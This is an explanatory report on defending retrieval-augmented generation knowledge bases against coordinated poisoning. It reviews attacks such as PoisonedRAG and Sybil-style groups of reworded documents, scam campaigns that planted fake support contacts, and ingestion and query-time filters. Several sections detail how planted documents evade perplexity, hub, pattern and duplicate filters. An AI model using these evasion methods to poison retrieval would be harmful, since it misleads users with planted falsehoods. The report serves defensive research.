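# Defending Retrieval Knowledge Bases Against Coordinated Poisoning: Filtering at Ingestion or Acting at Query Time

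## How retrieval systems work and where poisoning enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first fetching documents from a stored collection, called the knowledge base, and placing them in a language model's prompt. Researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of RAG security by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026). A language model on its own has only its training data to draw on, so its answers go out of date, and it tends to invent plausible replies about topics its training data doesn't cover, such as a company's internal rules. With RAG, the operator can keep the knowledge base current without changing the model.

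Anyone who can add documents to the knowledge base can also influence the answers. Poisoning means adding documents to make the system give an answer the attacker chose. It often takes no break-in because, as Pathak and Sharma (2026) point out in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, many knowledge bases continuously take in text from public wikis, forums, crawled web pages, user uploads and support tickets. Pathak and Sharma argue that inspecting documents before they are added must fail against coordinated poisoning, in which an attacker plants several documents that each pass inspection and together determine the answer to one question. If they are right, defenders have to choose where to act as carefully as they choose what to test for.

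### From document to answer

A ferry company, for example, might have an automated support assistant. When an employee adds the company's refund policy to the assistant's knowledge base, software splits the policy into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs each. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise, because long chunks obscure the main point and short ones can split an idea. Researchers usually call each chunk a "document" because it is the unit the system retrieves, and the word has that meaning here.

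An embedding model then turns each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. BGE-large, the embedding model in Pathak and Sharma's main experiments, produces 1,024 numbers per text. The system stores the embeddings in an index for fast search. Systems with large indexes usually find the nearest embeddings approximately, to avoid comparing every query with every document.

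Now a passenger asks: "How long do I have to claim a refund for a cancelled crossing?" The system embeds the question too and measures how close it lies to the stored documents. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers *q* and *d*:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system keeps the *k* documents with the highest scores, called the top-k. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares a shortlist of documents with the question more closely and reorders them. The software then puts the question and the top-k documents into a prompt, and the language model uses them to write its answer.

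Suppose the assistant retrieves three documents, and an outsider adds texts stating that passengers have only three days to file a claim. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Similarity to the question | Top 3 before the attack | Top 3 with one planted text | Top 3 with three planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text A | 0.86 | – | yes | yes |
| Planted text B | 0.85 | – | – | yes |
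| Planted text C | 0.84 | – | – | yes |
| Refund policy, cancellations | 0.81 | yes | yes | no |
| Passenger questions on refunds | 0.76 | yes | yes | no |
| Rebooking rules | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
| Refund policy, freight | 0.62 | no | no | no |

Before the attack, a new document needed a score above 0.70 to reach the model. After the attacker plants three texts, the true policy is still intact in the knowledge base, but it ranks fourth and the model never receives it. A larger collection would not prevent this, because adding a million documents that score below 0.70 would leave the table unchanged. Pathak and Sharma make the same observation about real indexes, where the number of planted documents an attacker needs depends on *k* and on how many documents are close to the question.

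### Two conditions for a successful plant

*PoisonedRAG*, posted by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, defined the problem for later defenders. It reduced the attack to two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the planted text must rank among the top-k results for the target query, the question whose answer the attacker wants to control. Under the generation condition, the text must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer once it is in the prompt.

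They measured the attack success rate, the share of target queries for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Their main result was a 90% success rate with five planted texts per question in a database of millions of texts.

The experiments used three public question-answering collections with between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and 100 target questions from each. Every question had a short factual answer, and GPT-4 supplied a wrong one that the attacker tried to make the system give. The simulated attacker could not read the knowledge base or query the language model, and in the harder setting had no access to the retriever either. Success rates in that setting still ranged from 88% to 99% across eight language models. Without the attack, the default system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

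The comparison attacks show why both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries matched to Wikipedia, texts built only to be retrieved filled all of the top five places but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 3% of the time. Texts written only to mislead took just under half of the places, which limited their success rate to 69%. Texts that met both conditions took 96% of the places and succeeded on 97% of the questions.

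Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Checking by hand lowered the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%. The same attack succeeded somewhat less often, 73% to 87% of the time, against Self-RAG and CRAG, which add a step to assess the retrieved texts. The models are several generations old, so these percentages describe the systems of 2024, but Mu and colleagues still use the two conditions to explain poisoning in 2026.

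The number of texts retrieved, relative to the number planted, matters a great deal for defence. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker planted five, so every retrieved text could be the attacker's. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five, the results included genuine texts and the attack's success rate fell.

The paper also tested some simple defences. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, could not separate out the planted texts without also flagging a large share of clean ones, because the planted texts were mostly ordinary prose. Rewording the user's question before retrieval helped a little, lowering the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents.

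### One document, a hub, or a group

In the ferry example, a single planted text took one of the three retrieved places. The true policy still reached the model, so the prompt contained two conflicting deadlines, and the attack's success depended on which one the model preferred. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The attack's success rate rose with that number and became very high once more than three of the five were planted.

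A hub, by contrast, is a single document that the system retrieves for unusually many queries. The same text might appear in results for questions about refunds, timetables and lost luggage. A hub can therefore reach many users, but it is also conspicuous, because a defender can count how many reference queries would retrieve it.

Coordinated poisoning aims several documents at one query. Each is relevant to that query and little else, so none looks like a hub, but together they can push every genuine document out of the top-k. Pathak and Sharma liken this to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The attacker can submit the documents weeks apart and from different accounts. *PoisonedRAG* had already aimed five texts at each query, but Zou and colleagues wrote each text independently and faced no ingestion filter. In Pathak and Sharma's version, every document must pass such a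 filter.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on queries fixed in advance from attacks meant to work across queries that nobody has asked yet. Of the 64 attack papers it classifies, 31 deal with unknown future queries or records, compared with only 2 of the 56 defence papers. Coordinated poisoning of a single question belongs to the first, better-defended category, yet it is still difficult to stop at ingestion.

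### Training data and hidden instructions

People use the word "poisoning" for other attacks too, and the remedies differ.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker gets text into the data used to train a model. This changes the model's parameters, and nobody can delete the change as they would a file. Zou and colleagues note that such an attack is hard when the operator uses a model released by a large technology company. Poisoning a knowledge base leaves the parameters unchanged. The attack can begin as soon as the planted text is indexed, and it ends when the operator has removed every copy.

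Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, are commands addressed to the model, such as a line in a web page ordering it to recommend a certain product. The poisoned documents this report covers contain a claim and no command, so a scanner that looks for commands will not flag a sentence such as "Passengers have three days to claim." Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions reliably with few false alarms. In their own tests on Natural Questions, planted instructions succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 97% for planted claims. A single document can contain both planted instructions and planted claims.

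### Planting in practice

Scammers and propagandists already plant text in bulk for AI systems to find. In September 2026 the security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz reported false customer-support contacts in the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. They called the campaign Dark Sourcery, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Израильские эксперты* (2026). Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The scammers published large numbers of posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages, many of them on government and university websites. A traveller trying to change a booking could reach a call centre that charged far more than the airline. Globes reports that removing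 a page often achieved little because AI systems kept using archived copies.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) reports that the researchers' system flagged an attack when an answer contained a wrong number, link or address and relied on a source that appeared to exist to spread false information. The researchers therefore observed the false contacts and the pages behind them, but judged each page's purpose from its content. The claim that the number of pages produced the false answers is also an inference, because an outside observer of a live service cannot remove the planted pages and repeat the query, as Zou and colleagues could in the laboratory.

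The same question did not bring up the false contact every time. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", and Google ruled it "out of scope" for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI's reason is weak, because a system whose answers vary between runs can still mislead a fraction of its users every day, and researchers can measure that fraction by asking the same question repeatedly.

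Other investigators had found much the same thing. The security company Aurascape (2025) described fake airline support numbers on compromised government and university sites, in blogs and in Yelp reviews. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* traces a scammer's number in an AI Overview to malicious PDFs, and notes that the summary mixed the number with legitimate advice. Aurascape sells AI security, so its claim to have found the first such campaign calls for some caution, but the findings support one another.

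Propaganda is a less certain case. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, exposed a Russian network called Pravda with more than 150 fake news sites and few human readers. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports NewsGuard's finding that Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot cited the network's disinformation. NewsGuard observed those citations, but the further claim that models will absorb the material in training is only a likelihood, and it concerns the poisoning of training data rather than retrieval.

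The evidence is even weaker in the case of a fake American think tank with Israeli funding. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* discusses the case, drawing on reporting by *The Guardian*. The think tank's website published a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days, in what *The Guardian* called an effort to prime chatbots. This establishes bulk planting and a motive, but not that any chatbot's answers changed.

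The company Podqi asked three chatbots shopping questions about some 151 brands. Sites that impersonated retailers or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Such sites can appear in answers without any coordinated effort behind them.

All of these cases involve chatbots that search the open web, where ranking depends on many factors besides embeddings. A company that runs its own knowledge base, by contrast, decides what goes into it. The campaigns show that attackers will produce thousands of documents and place them on sites that people trust, but not that planted pages filled the whole top-k, the condition Pathak and Sharma study.

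### Where a defence can act

A defender can step in at four points between a document's arrival and the answer, with different information at each.

| Point | What the defender has | What the defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The text and its embedding, the existing collection, a set of reference queries, and the submitter's identity if the system records it | The questions users will ask, and the documents still to come |
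| After admission | The same, plus later arrivals and a growing log of queries and retrievals | Questions that nobody has asked yet |
| Retrieval | The user's actual question, the top-k documents and their scores, and the log so far | The answer |
| Answer | All of this, plus the generated text and any trial answers made with some documents left out | A guaranteed source of truth |

An ingestion filter, or admission gate, tests documents as they arrive. It uses reference queries, called sentinel queries, in place of the questions users have not yet asked. A document's provenance is the evidence of who produced it and how it reached the knowledge base, which many open channels do not record. A record of demand is the log of what users ask and which documents those queries retrieve, so it exists only once people use the system. Query-time defences act when the system retrieves documents or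 produces an answer.

Pathak and Sharma call a document's arrival the earliest and cheapest point at which to act. A harmful document stopped then never reaches a user. Every later check allows some exposure, measured as the time or number of retrievals before the operator withdraws the document. Yet researchers have done little work on protecting the knowledge base itself. Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that mainly poison it before retrieval, but only 4 defences that mainly protect its integrity through provenance, checks or clean-up. Their figures come from 135 works, of which experts picked 132 from 552 eligible ones and added 3 by following up references. The exact ratio therefore partly reflects which works were selected, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about ten to one.

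A detector's recall is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that rejects everything has perfect recall. Zou and colleagues use "recall" differently, for the share of planted texts that the system retrieves.

Attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections. Suppose 10 of 10,000 incoming documents are planted. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 planted documents and about 100 harmless ones, so about one in twelve documents sent to a reviewer is planted. At a 10% false-positive rate, the reviewer would have to check about 1,000 harmless documents to find the same 9 planted ones.

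It also matters whether recall counts documents or attacks. If a filter catches each planted document with 90% probability and its errors are independent, the chance that all three of the ferry attacker's texts get through is one in a thousand. But the three texts have the same subject and nearly the same embedding, so a filter that passes one will probably pass the other two.

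## How several ordinary documents take over one query

The planted texts in the ferry example had invented scores and faced no filter. Pathak and Sharma attempted the same takeover with a real embedding model and their own filter, designed to catch hubs. They had proposed the filter two months earlier in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026). It counts the sentinel queries that would retrieve each new document and holds the document back if the count reaches about four out of some 5,570. That paper did not cover attacks that target a single query or attacks that use several documents, and coordinated poisoning does both.

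### Close to one query, far from the others

Most embedding models crowd texts together instead of spreading them evenly in every direction, a property called anisotropy. Researchers often measure it as the average cosine similarity between random texts, which would be near 0 if the spread were even. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh found that the word representations of three language models occupied a "narrow cone" of the space. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reviews later work, which found that the embeddings drift in one shared direction and look like a cone only in fewer dimensions.

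The shared direction is the more useful picture here. Let *μ* be the average direction of all queries, and give every vector a length of 1. The similarity of a query *q* and a document *d* then has two parts:

$$\cos(q,d)=(q\cdot\mu)(d\cdot\mu)+q_\perp\cdot d_\perp$$

The first term comes from the shared direction and raises a document's similarity to nearly every query. The second comes from the rest of each vector and reflects the particular subject. A document with a large shared part tends to be close to many sentinels, so the filter detects it. But if few sentinels cover a document's subject, it can match its own query very closely and still be close to almost none of them.

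Pathak and Sharma tested 10,200 queries by giving an imaginary document the same embedding as each query. The filter let the document through for 50.6% of the queries, including 60.9% of those far from the average direction and 38.4% of those near it. For the rest, a small shift away from the average direction got the document past the filter, and the shifted document typically kept a similarity of 0.986 to the query.

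The outskirts of the embedding space are easier to attack, but the centre is still vulnerable. The correlation between a query's closeness to the average and the number of sentinels its document attracts is only 0.21, and the full attack worked about equally well on central and outlying queries. It also worked however crowded the space was. Ten planted documents took between 9.7 and 10 of the top ten places across five embedding models, whose average similarity between queries ranged from 0.06 to 0.74. In contrast, Ben-Tov and Sharif's *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) reported that models with more evenly spread embeddings better resisted a different poisoning attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) calls the link between geometry and robustness underexplored. Anisotropy helps explain why hubs are conspicuous, but it is a poor predictor of which embedding model would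 withstand a coordinated attack.

### Filling the top ten

The main tests used 100,000 documents on finance and biomedicine, the BGE-large embedding model and a top-k of ten. The tenth genuine result for a target query had a similarity of about 0.68, which is low for this family of models. Its developers warn in *bge base en* that even unrelated sentences can score above 0.5, although version 1.5, which Pathak and Sharma used, eases the problem. The planted documents scored about 0.98, which places them about 11 degrees from the query, compared with about 47 degrees for the tenth genuine result.

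With that much of a lead, each planted document takes one of the *k* places until none are left, so an attacker who plants *m* documents takes min(*m*, *k*) places. One document took one place, three took three and five took five. Ten took 9.96 on average over five runs, and in 99% of the attacks every planted document passed the filter.

Pathak and Sharma's formula counts planted documents that score above the tenth genuine result, but such a document could still rank below the other nine. This hardly matters at 0.98, and they also checked the result directly by adding the documents to a live index and running the queries. The attacker's documents took an average of 9.9 of the ten places returned, and at least half of them for every target.

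The gap between 0.98 and 0.68 also gives the attacker room to make the documents less alike. If two documents each have similarity *c* to the query, their similarity to each other is at least

$$2c^2-1$$

At *c* = 0.98, the minimum similarity between any two of the documents is 0.92, so they must be close neighbours, and a filter that looks for tight clusters may detect them. At *c* = 0.92, the minimum drops to 0.69. Pathak and Sharma found that documents this far apart could still fill the whole top ten. An attacker can therefore give up some of the documents' lead in similarity to the query to make them more varied, and so harder to detect by clustering.

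### From vectors to text and answers

The figures of 0.98 and 9.96 are for vectors that Pathak and Sharma constructed, but a real attacker has to submit text. Their automated search for text with suitable embeddings produced gibberish with an average similarity of 0.77 to the target. Single texts of this kind entered the top ten for 92% of targets, but only 67% got past the hub filter, and a perplexity filter caught all of them.

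Planted documents written in ordinary prose did better. Their median perplexity was 33, compared with 41 for genuine documents in the collection, and the perplexity filter caught none of them. In the end-to-end test, ten such documents per target took all ten retrieval places, and all passed the hub filter. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then gave the planted claim in 88% of its answers, compared with none without the attack.

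The 0% baseline is expected, because the planted claim was an arbitrary code that existed nowhere else. A code makes the result easy to measure, but it is an unusual kind of false claim. The model had no prior belief about it, and no genuine document in the prompt contradicted it. The test shows that a small model usually repeats what it reads when the attacker controls all of it. It is weaker evidence of how a model handles a plausible falsehood that conflicts with what it already knows.

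An attacker may not need to fill the whole top ten. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack with five planted passages per question. On Natural Questions it succeeded 92 times out of 100, and in 91 of those cases one of the five passages was enough to reproduce the result. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, kept the question and the genuine evidence fixed and varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The attack success rate was 6% with none, 48% with one, 54% with two and 58% with three.

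The first passage caused most of the harm to an undefended system. The others matter more when a defence compares documents or takes a vote among them, because they can make the attacker's claim the majority view.

Li and colleagues also show how much a takeover depends on getting the planted passages close to the query. They planted three differently worded passages per question and retrieved five passages in total. When they inserted the planted passages directly into the shortlist that the retriever reorders, all three reached the top five in 53% of cases. When the passages had to get through the first round of search like any other document, that figure fell to 20%, though at least one still got through in 77%.

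### Why a larger knowledge base offers little protection

As in the ferry example, an attacker does not need more documents when the knowledge base is larger, because only documents near the query are candidates for retrieval. Pathak and Sharma add that a larger knowledge base does not help the filter either, since whether a document passes depends on the sentinels.

This geometric argument holds only while the planted documents outscore newly added ones. Adding documents can never lower the score needed to enter the top ten, and it raises that score if some of them are relevant. Constructed vectors scoring 0.98 have a large margin, but real texts scoring 0.77 have a much smaller one.

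Experiments with other attacks fit this account. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested one on samples of Wikipedia and found that it reached the top ten 86% of the time with 100,000 passages and still 74% of the time with 21 million, a collection 210 times larger.

Adding relevant documents lowers the attack's success rate far more. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) expanded several question-answering collections with extra texts that gave the correct answer to the target questions. In the harder setting for *PoisonedRAG*, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, its success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one document. An operator could protect a few important questions this way, such as one about the company's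 refund deadline. Covering every question someone might ask would be hard, and Pathak and Sharma's attacker can choose a subject that the knowledge base barely covers.

Retrieving more documents makes a complete takeover harder, because the attacker must plant one document for every place in the results. But a partial takeover can still work. In their 2024 tests, Zou and colleagues planted five texts and retrieved 50, so about nine in ten of the texts the model read were genuine. The attack still succeeded on 41% to 43% of HotpotQA questions.

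### Six wordings of one false answer

The easiest way to plant ten documents is to submit one document ten times, and the obvious countermeasure is to remove near-duplicates. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, test what happens when the documents make the same false claim in different words. They call such a group "polymorphic" and a group of near-identical copies "monomorphic".

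The benchmark has 3,145 questions, 1,145 from Natural Questions and 2,000 from HotpotQA. For each question, one language model wrote six passages supporting the same wrong answer. A second model rejected groups in which too many passages supported only the correct answer, leaving 2,982 groups. The researchers inspected 100 of these by hand, and 76 met their strict standard for supporting the wrong answer. Attack success was 3.6 percentage points higher in those 76, so the results with the weaker groups included slightly understate the attack's effectiveness.

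Lee and Kim measured overlap in wording by dividing the number of distinct words two passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They also measured similarity with the embedding model E5. The table gives the results for 500 questions.

| Filter | Groups of copies flagged | Reworded groups flagged | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | not reported |
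| Embedding similarity of 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0% in the first row is less decisive than it looks, because Lee and Kim had already discarded groups whose passages overlapped by more than 0.60, leaving almost nothing for a filter set at 0.60 to catch. But an attacker who knows the threshold could do the same, since rewording text takes little effort.

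Embedding filters do much better, because passages that answer the same question in the same way have similar embeddings even when their wording differs. *GuardRAG* (2026) found the same pattern in three other attacks, where the poisoned documents lay closer to one another than to the genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases.

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter caught 86% of the reworded groups and flagged only 1.8% of legitimate pairs. The first figure is per group but the second is per pair, and a legitimate batch of six documents on one topic contains 15 pairs. If the filter stopped a batch whenever it flagged any pair, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 24% of such batches. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but 1.8% understates how often the filter would stop legitimate batches.

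Lee and Kim also report that a perplexity filter flagged 99% of the reworded groups. The filter flagged fluent text, defined as text with a perplexity below 100. The median genuine document in Pathak and Sharma's collection had a perplexity of 41, so the same rule would reject more than half of that collection.

Rewording changed the answers as well as the detection rate. To compare copies with reworded passages fairly, Lee and Kim showed the model ten passages each time: six planted, two supporting the correct answer and two fillers. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time with copies and 22.8% of the time with reworded passages. The model may have treated differently worded passages as independent sources. The difference could also arise because six different passages give the attacker six chances to write a convincing one, while six copies give only one. The experiment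 doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one model.

Repeating a document seems to matter much less when the retrieved documents don't conflict. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies or paraphrases of the same document and found almost no change in how often they answered correctly.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

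With copies, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer only 4% of the time, but it was right only 16.4% of the time, slightly less often than with reworded passages. The attack success rate alone would make the system look safe. Lee and Kim therefore sort answers into four categories: the correct answer, the attacker's answer, a refusal to answer (abstention), and any other wrong answer (drift).

The next table compares two of the five models, using one of the two retrieval systems and all 2,982 groups. In the ordinary attack, the planted passages compete with genuine ones to be retrieved. In the last condition, the model always receives the fixed set of ten passages.

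| Model and condition | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no attack | 46.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordinary attack | 34.9% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fixed passages | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no attack | 44.9% | 0.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ordinary attack | 32.8% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 32.9% |
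| GPT-OSS-120B, fixed passages | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |

With fixed passages, the two models gave the attacker's answer equally often, but one tended to abstain and the other to give a different wrong answer (drift). The attack success rate does not distinguish these outcomes, although a passenger is better off with "I don't know" than with a made-up deadline. Part of the contrast is an artefact, because GPT-OSS-120B ran out of space on 14% to 23% of its replies and the scoring counted those unfinished replies as drift.

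Lee and Kim stress that abstention and drift together made up 47% to 66% of answers under the ordinary attack. The attack did not cause most of that, since the combined share was slightly higher without it for every model and both retrieval systems. Comparing each question's answers with and without the attack gives a better measure. Of the questions Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly without the attack, it still answered 30% correctly when it saw the fixed passages, gave the attacker's answer to 26%, abstained on 31% and drifted on 12%. The attack success rate therefore measures a little over a third of the harm on those questions.

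The rate can also be too high. Many studies follow *PoisonedRAG* in counting any reply that contains the attacker's answer, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong scored the same replies this way and with a language model that judged whether each reply endorsed the answer. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question and no defence, 60 of 100 replies contained the attacker's answer, but the judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and gave no definite verdict on another nine. Its definite verdicts agreed with human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases.

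The 88% from Pathak and Sharma's test is hard to compare with the 15% to 22% for Lee and Kim's five models under the ordinary attack. The 88% comes from a complete takeover, whereas Lee and Kim's poisoned passages took about four of the ten places, and evidence for the correct answer was still present for 90% of the questions. Lee and Kim's prompt also showed the models how to answer "Unknown", and their scoring accepted only exact matches.

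### What the attacker knows and controls

In Pathak and Sharma's tests, the attacker can add documents but cannot change the embedding model, other people's documents or the search software. The attacker knows the embedding model, the filter, its threshold and every sentinel query. Pathak and Sharma call their claims conservative because a weaker attacker would face a harder task. Assuming such a strong attacker is right for a defender preparing for the worst case, but it tends to overstate how often real attacks would succeed. Keeping the sentinel queries secret might also help more than the tests suggest.

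The attacker also knows the target query, an assumption shared by all seven targeted attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. None of those attacks requires the attacker to read the knowledge base. Real users, however, phrase the same question in many ways. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that slight rephrasing could halve the effectiveness of existing attacks, and that splitting documents into chunks could break up the planted text. They also built an attack that copes much better with both, so neither rephrasing nor chunking is a dependable defence.

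The retrieval system also matters. Pathak and Sharma tested systems that compare one embedding per document with one per query, and they leave open whether the attack carries over to systems that also match keywords. When Li and colleagues used a stronger model to rerank the shortlist, the success rate among questions where a planted passage got through fell from 56% to 47%. Lee and Kim's attacker has less inside knowledge than Pathak and Sharma's and can only query the retriever and the language model from outside. But their ordinary attack places the six passages directly in the shortlist, the same shortcut that made a large difference in Li and colleagues' tests.

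Finally, Pathak and Sharma assume that nobody checks who submits a document, so ten documents from one attacker can pass as the work of ten people.

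## What an ingestion filter can measure

When a document arrives, a filter can examine its wording, check its claims against stored documents, measure how close its embedding is to those of the sentinel queries, and compare it with other recent arrivals. None of these tests uses the question a user will eventually ask.

### How predictable the text is

The usual test of wording is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

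$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 33 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 33 equally likely tokens. To build a filter, the operator scores documents known to be genuine, finds the perplexity that only 1% of them exceed, and rejects new documents above it.

A filter that rejects text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, caught all of Pathak and Sharma's gibberish but none of their fluent planted documents. They made the gibberish with HotFlip, which swaps tokens to move a text's embedding towards a target. Its median perplexity was about 32,000 under GPT-2, the small model used for scoring. The fluent documents had slightly lower perplexity than genuine ones, so a threshold low enough to catch half of them would also reject more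 than half of the genuine collection.

*MIRAGE* (2025) found the same pattern with a newer scorer, a Qwen3 model. Median log perplexity was nearly 5 for text from GCG, another token-swapping method, but about 1 for the paper's own fluent poison, close to the median for genuine documents.

Researchers often summarise such tests with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. For an attack called DEJA, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.548 on Natural Questions, 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on FiQA, a collection of financial texts. The FiQA figure is far below chance because the planted texts were more fluent than the genuine ones. Reversing the filter to reject unusually predictable text would penalise the best-written genuine documents.

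Even for the *PoisonedRAG* passages, studies disagree about whether planted text has higher or lower perplexity than genuine text. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions from the original paper. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested the same attack's passages with GPT-2 and reports 0.77. Both figures may be right, because perplexity results depend on the scoring model and the genuine texts used for comparison. Even the higher AUC would not have helped an operator much, since a threshold set at the 99th percentile of genuine text missed every planted passage. When Kumar and Sahaym generated new medical passages from the attack's template, the same kind of filter missed only 6%.

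Scoring parts of a document separately may reveal more than scoring it whole. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found whole-text perplexity ineffective, so they split each text in two and looked for a large difference in perplexity between the halves or high perplexity in either. Their system does this at query time, but the calculation needs no query and could run at ingestion. Kumar and Sahaym defeated both the whole-text and split versions by padding planted text with genuine prose, which lowers the average perplexity.

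### Telltale wording

A filter can also look for phrases that attackers tend to use. Mohanty and colleagues' filter, Ingest Guard, scores each document on repetition, distance from the centre of the collection, and suspicious patterns. The pattern score adds 0.4 if a short document contains a question-like sentence, 0.5 if the document repeats the target question word for word, and 0.3 for stock phrases such as "verified records". Ingest Guard blocks a document if its combined score reaches 0.5.

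With two later defences, the guard cut the attack success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* passages from 79% to 1%. Leaving out the repeated question and giving each passage a plausible title lowered the guard's score from 0.500 to 0.000, and all 500 passages got through. These changes required no optimisation or access to the retriever. The original result also overstates what an ingestion filter could do, because such a filter would not know the target question and would have to check passages against a list of guesses.

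The repeated question comes from *PoisonedRAG*'s released code, which places it at the start of every poisoned passage. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that 8 used poison built this way. Some of the high detection rates in this field therefore partly measure how well a defence detects this one feature of *PoisonedRAG*. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

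Asking a language model whether a document looks poisoned is more flexible, but *MIRAGE* reports that GPT-4o mini classified the paper's fluent poisoned documents as safe. The model saw only the document, where a false refund deadline reads the same as a true one.

### Checking claims against the collection

A false deadline may still contradict the real policy, and a filter can look for the contradiction. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) tested such a filter. The filter retrieves the 30 stored documents closest to each new one and keeps those from other files with a similarity above 0.55. GPT-4o mini then checks the new document against each of these for conflicts. If it finds one, the system withholds the new document until a person decides whether to keep the old text, the new text or both.

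The researchers took documents assembled from short passages, replaced the answers in some passages with wrong ones, and uploaded both versions as PDFs. The model found 78.7% of the conflicting pairs, and 95.1% of its alarms were correct. Of 173 cases sent for review, 7 were false alarms. The model detected 67.4% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, which different people had worded independently. Some of those pairs were too dissimilar to be passed to the model, so the complete filter would have caught about 60%.

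The misses in the PDF test were typically pairs that differed in a single name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. A refund policy copied word for word, except with "30 days" changed to "3 days", would form such a pair with the original. If an attacker writes a new text instead, the lower detection rate for independently worded passages applies.

The filter reduced the share of the 200 affected questions for which an altered passage reached the language model from 85% to 18%. Zahweh and colleagues call this reduction an upper bound because the simulated reviewer always chose correctly. The effect on answers was small because the model seldom repeated the altered answer even without the filter. The share of answers containing it fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. Many of the substitutes were implausible, and a real attacker would choose more plausible ones.

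The test used conflicting revisions, and no attacker tried to evade the filter. A contradiction check needs a true document to compare against, so it offers little protection on a subject the knowledge base barely covers. If the planted document arrives first, the check flags the genuine one, and the reviewer has to know which is right.

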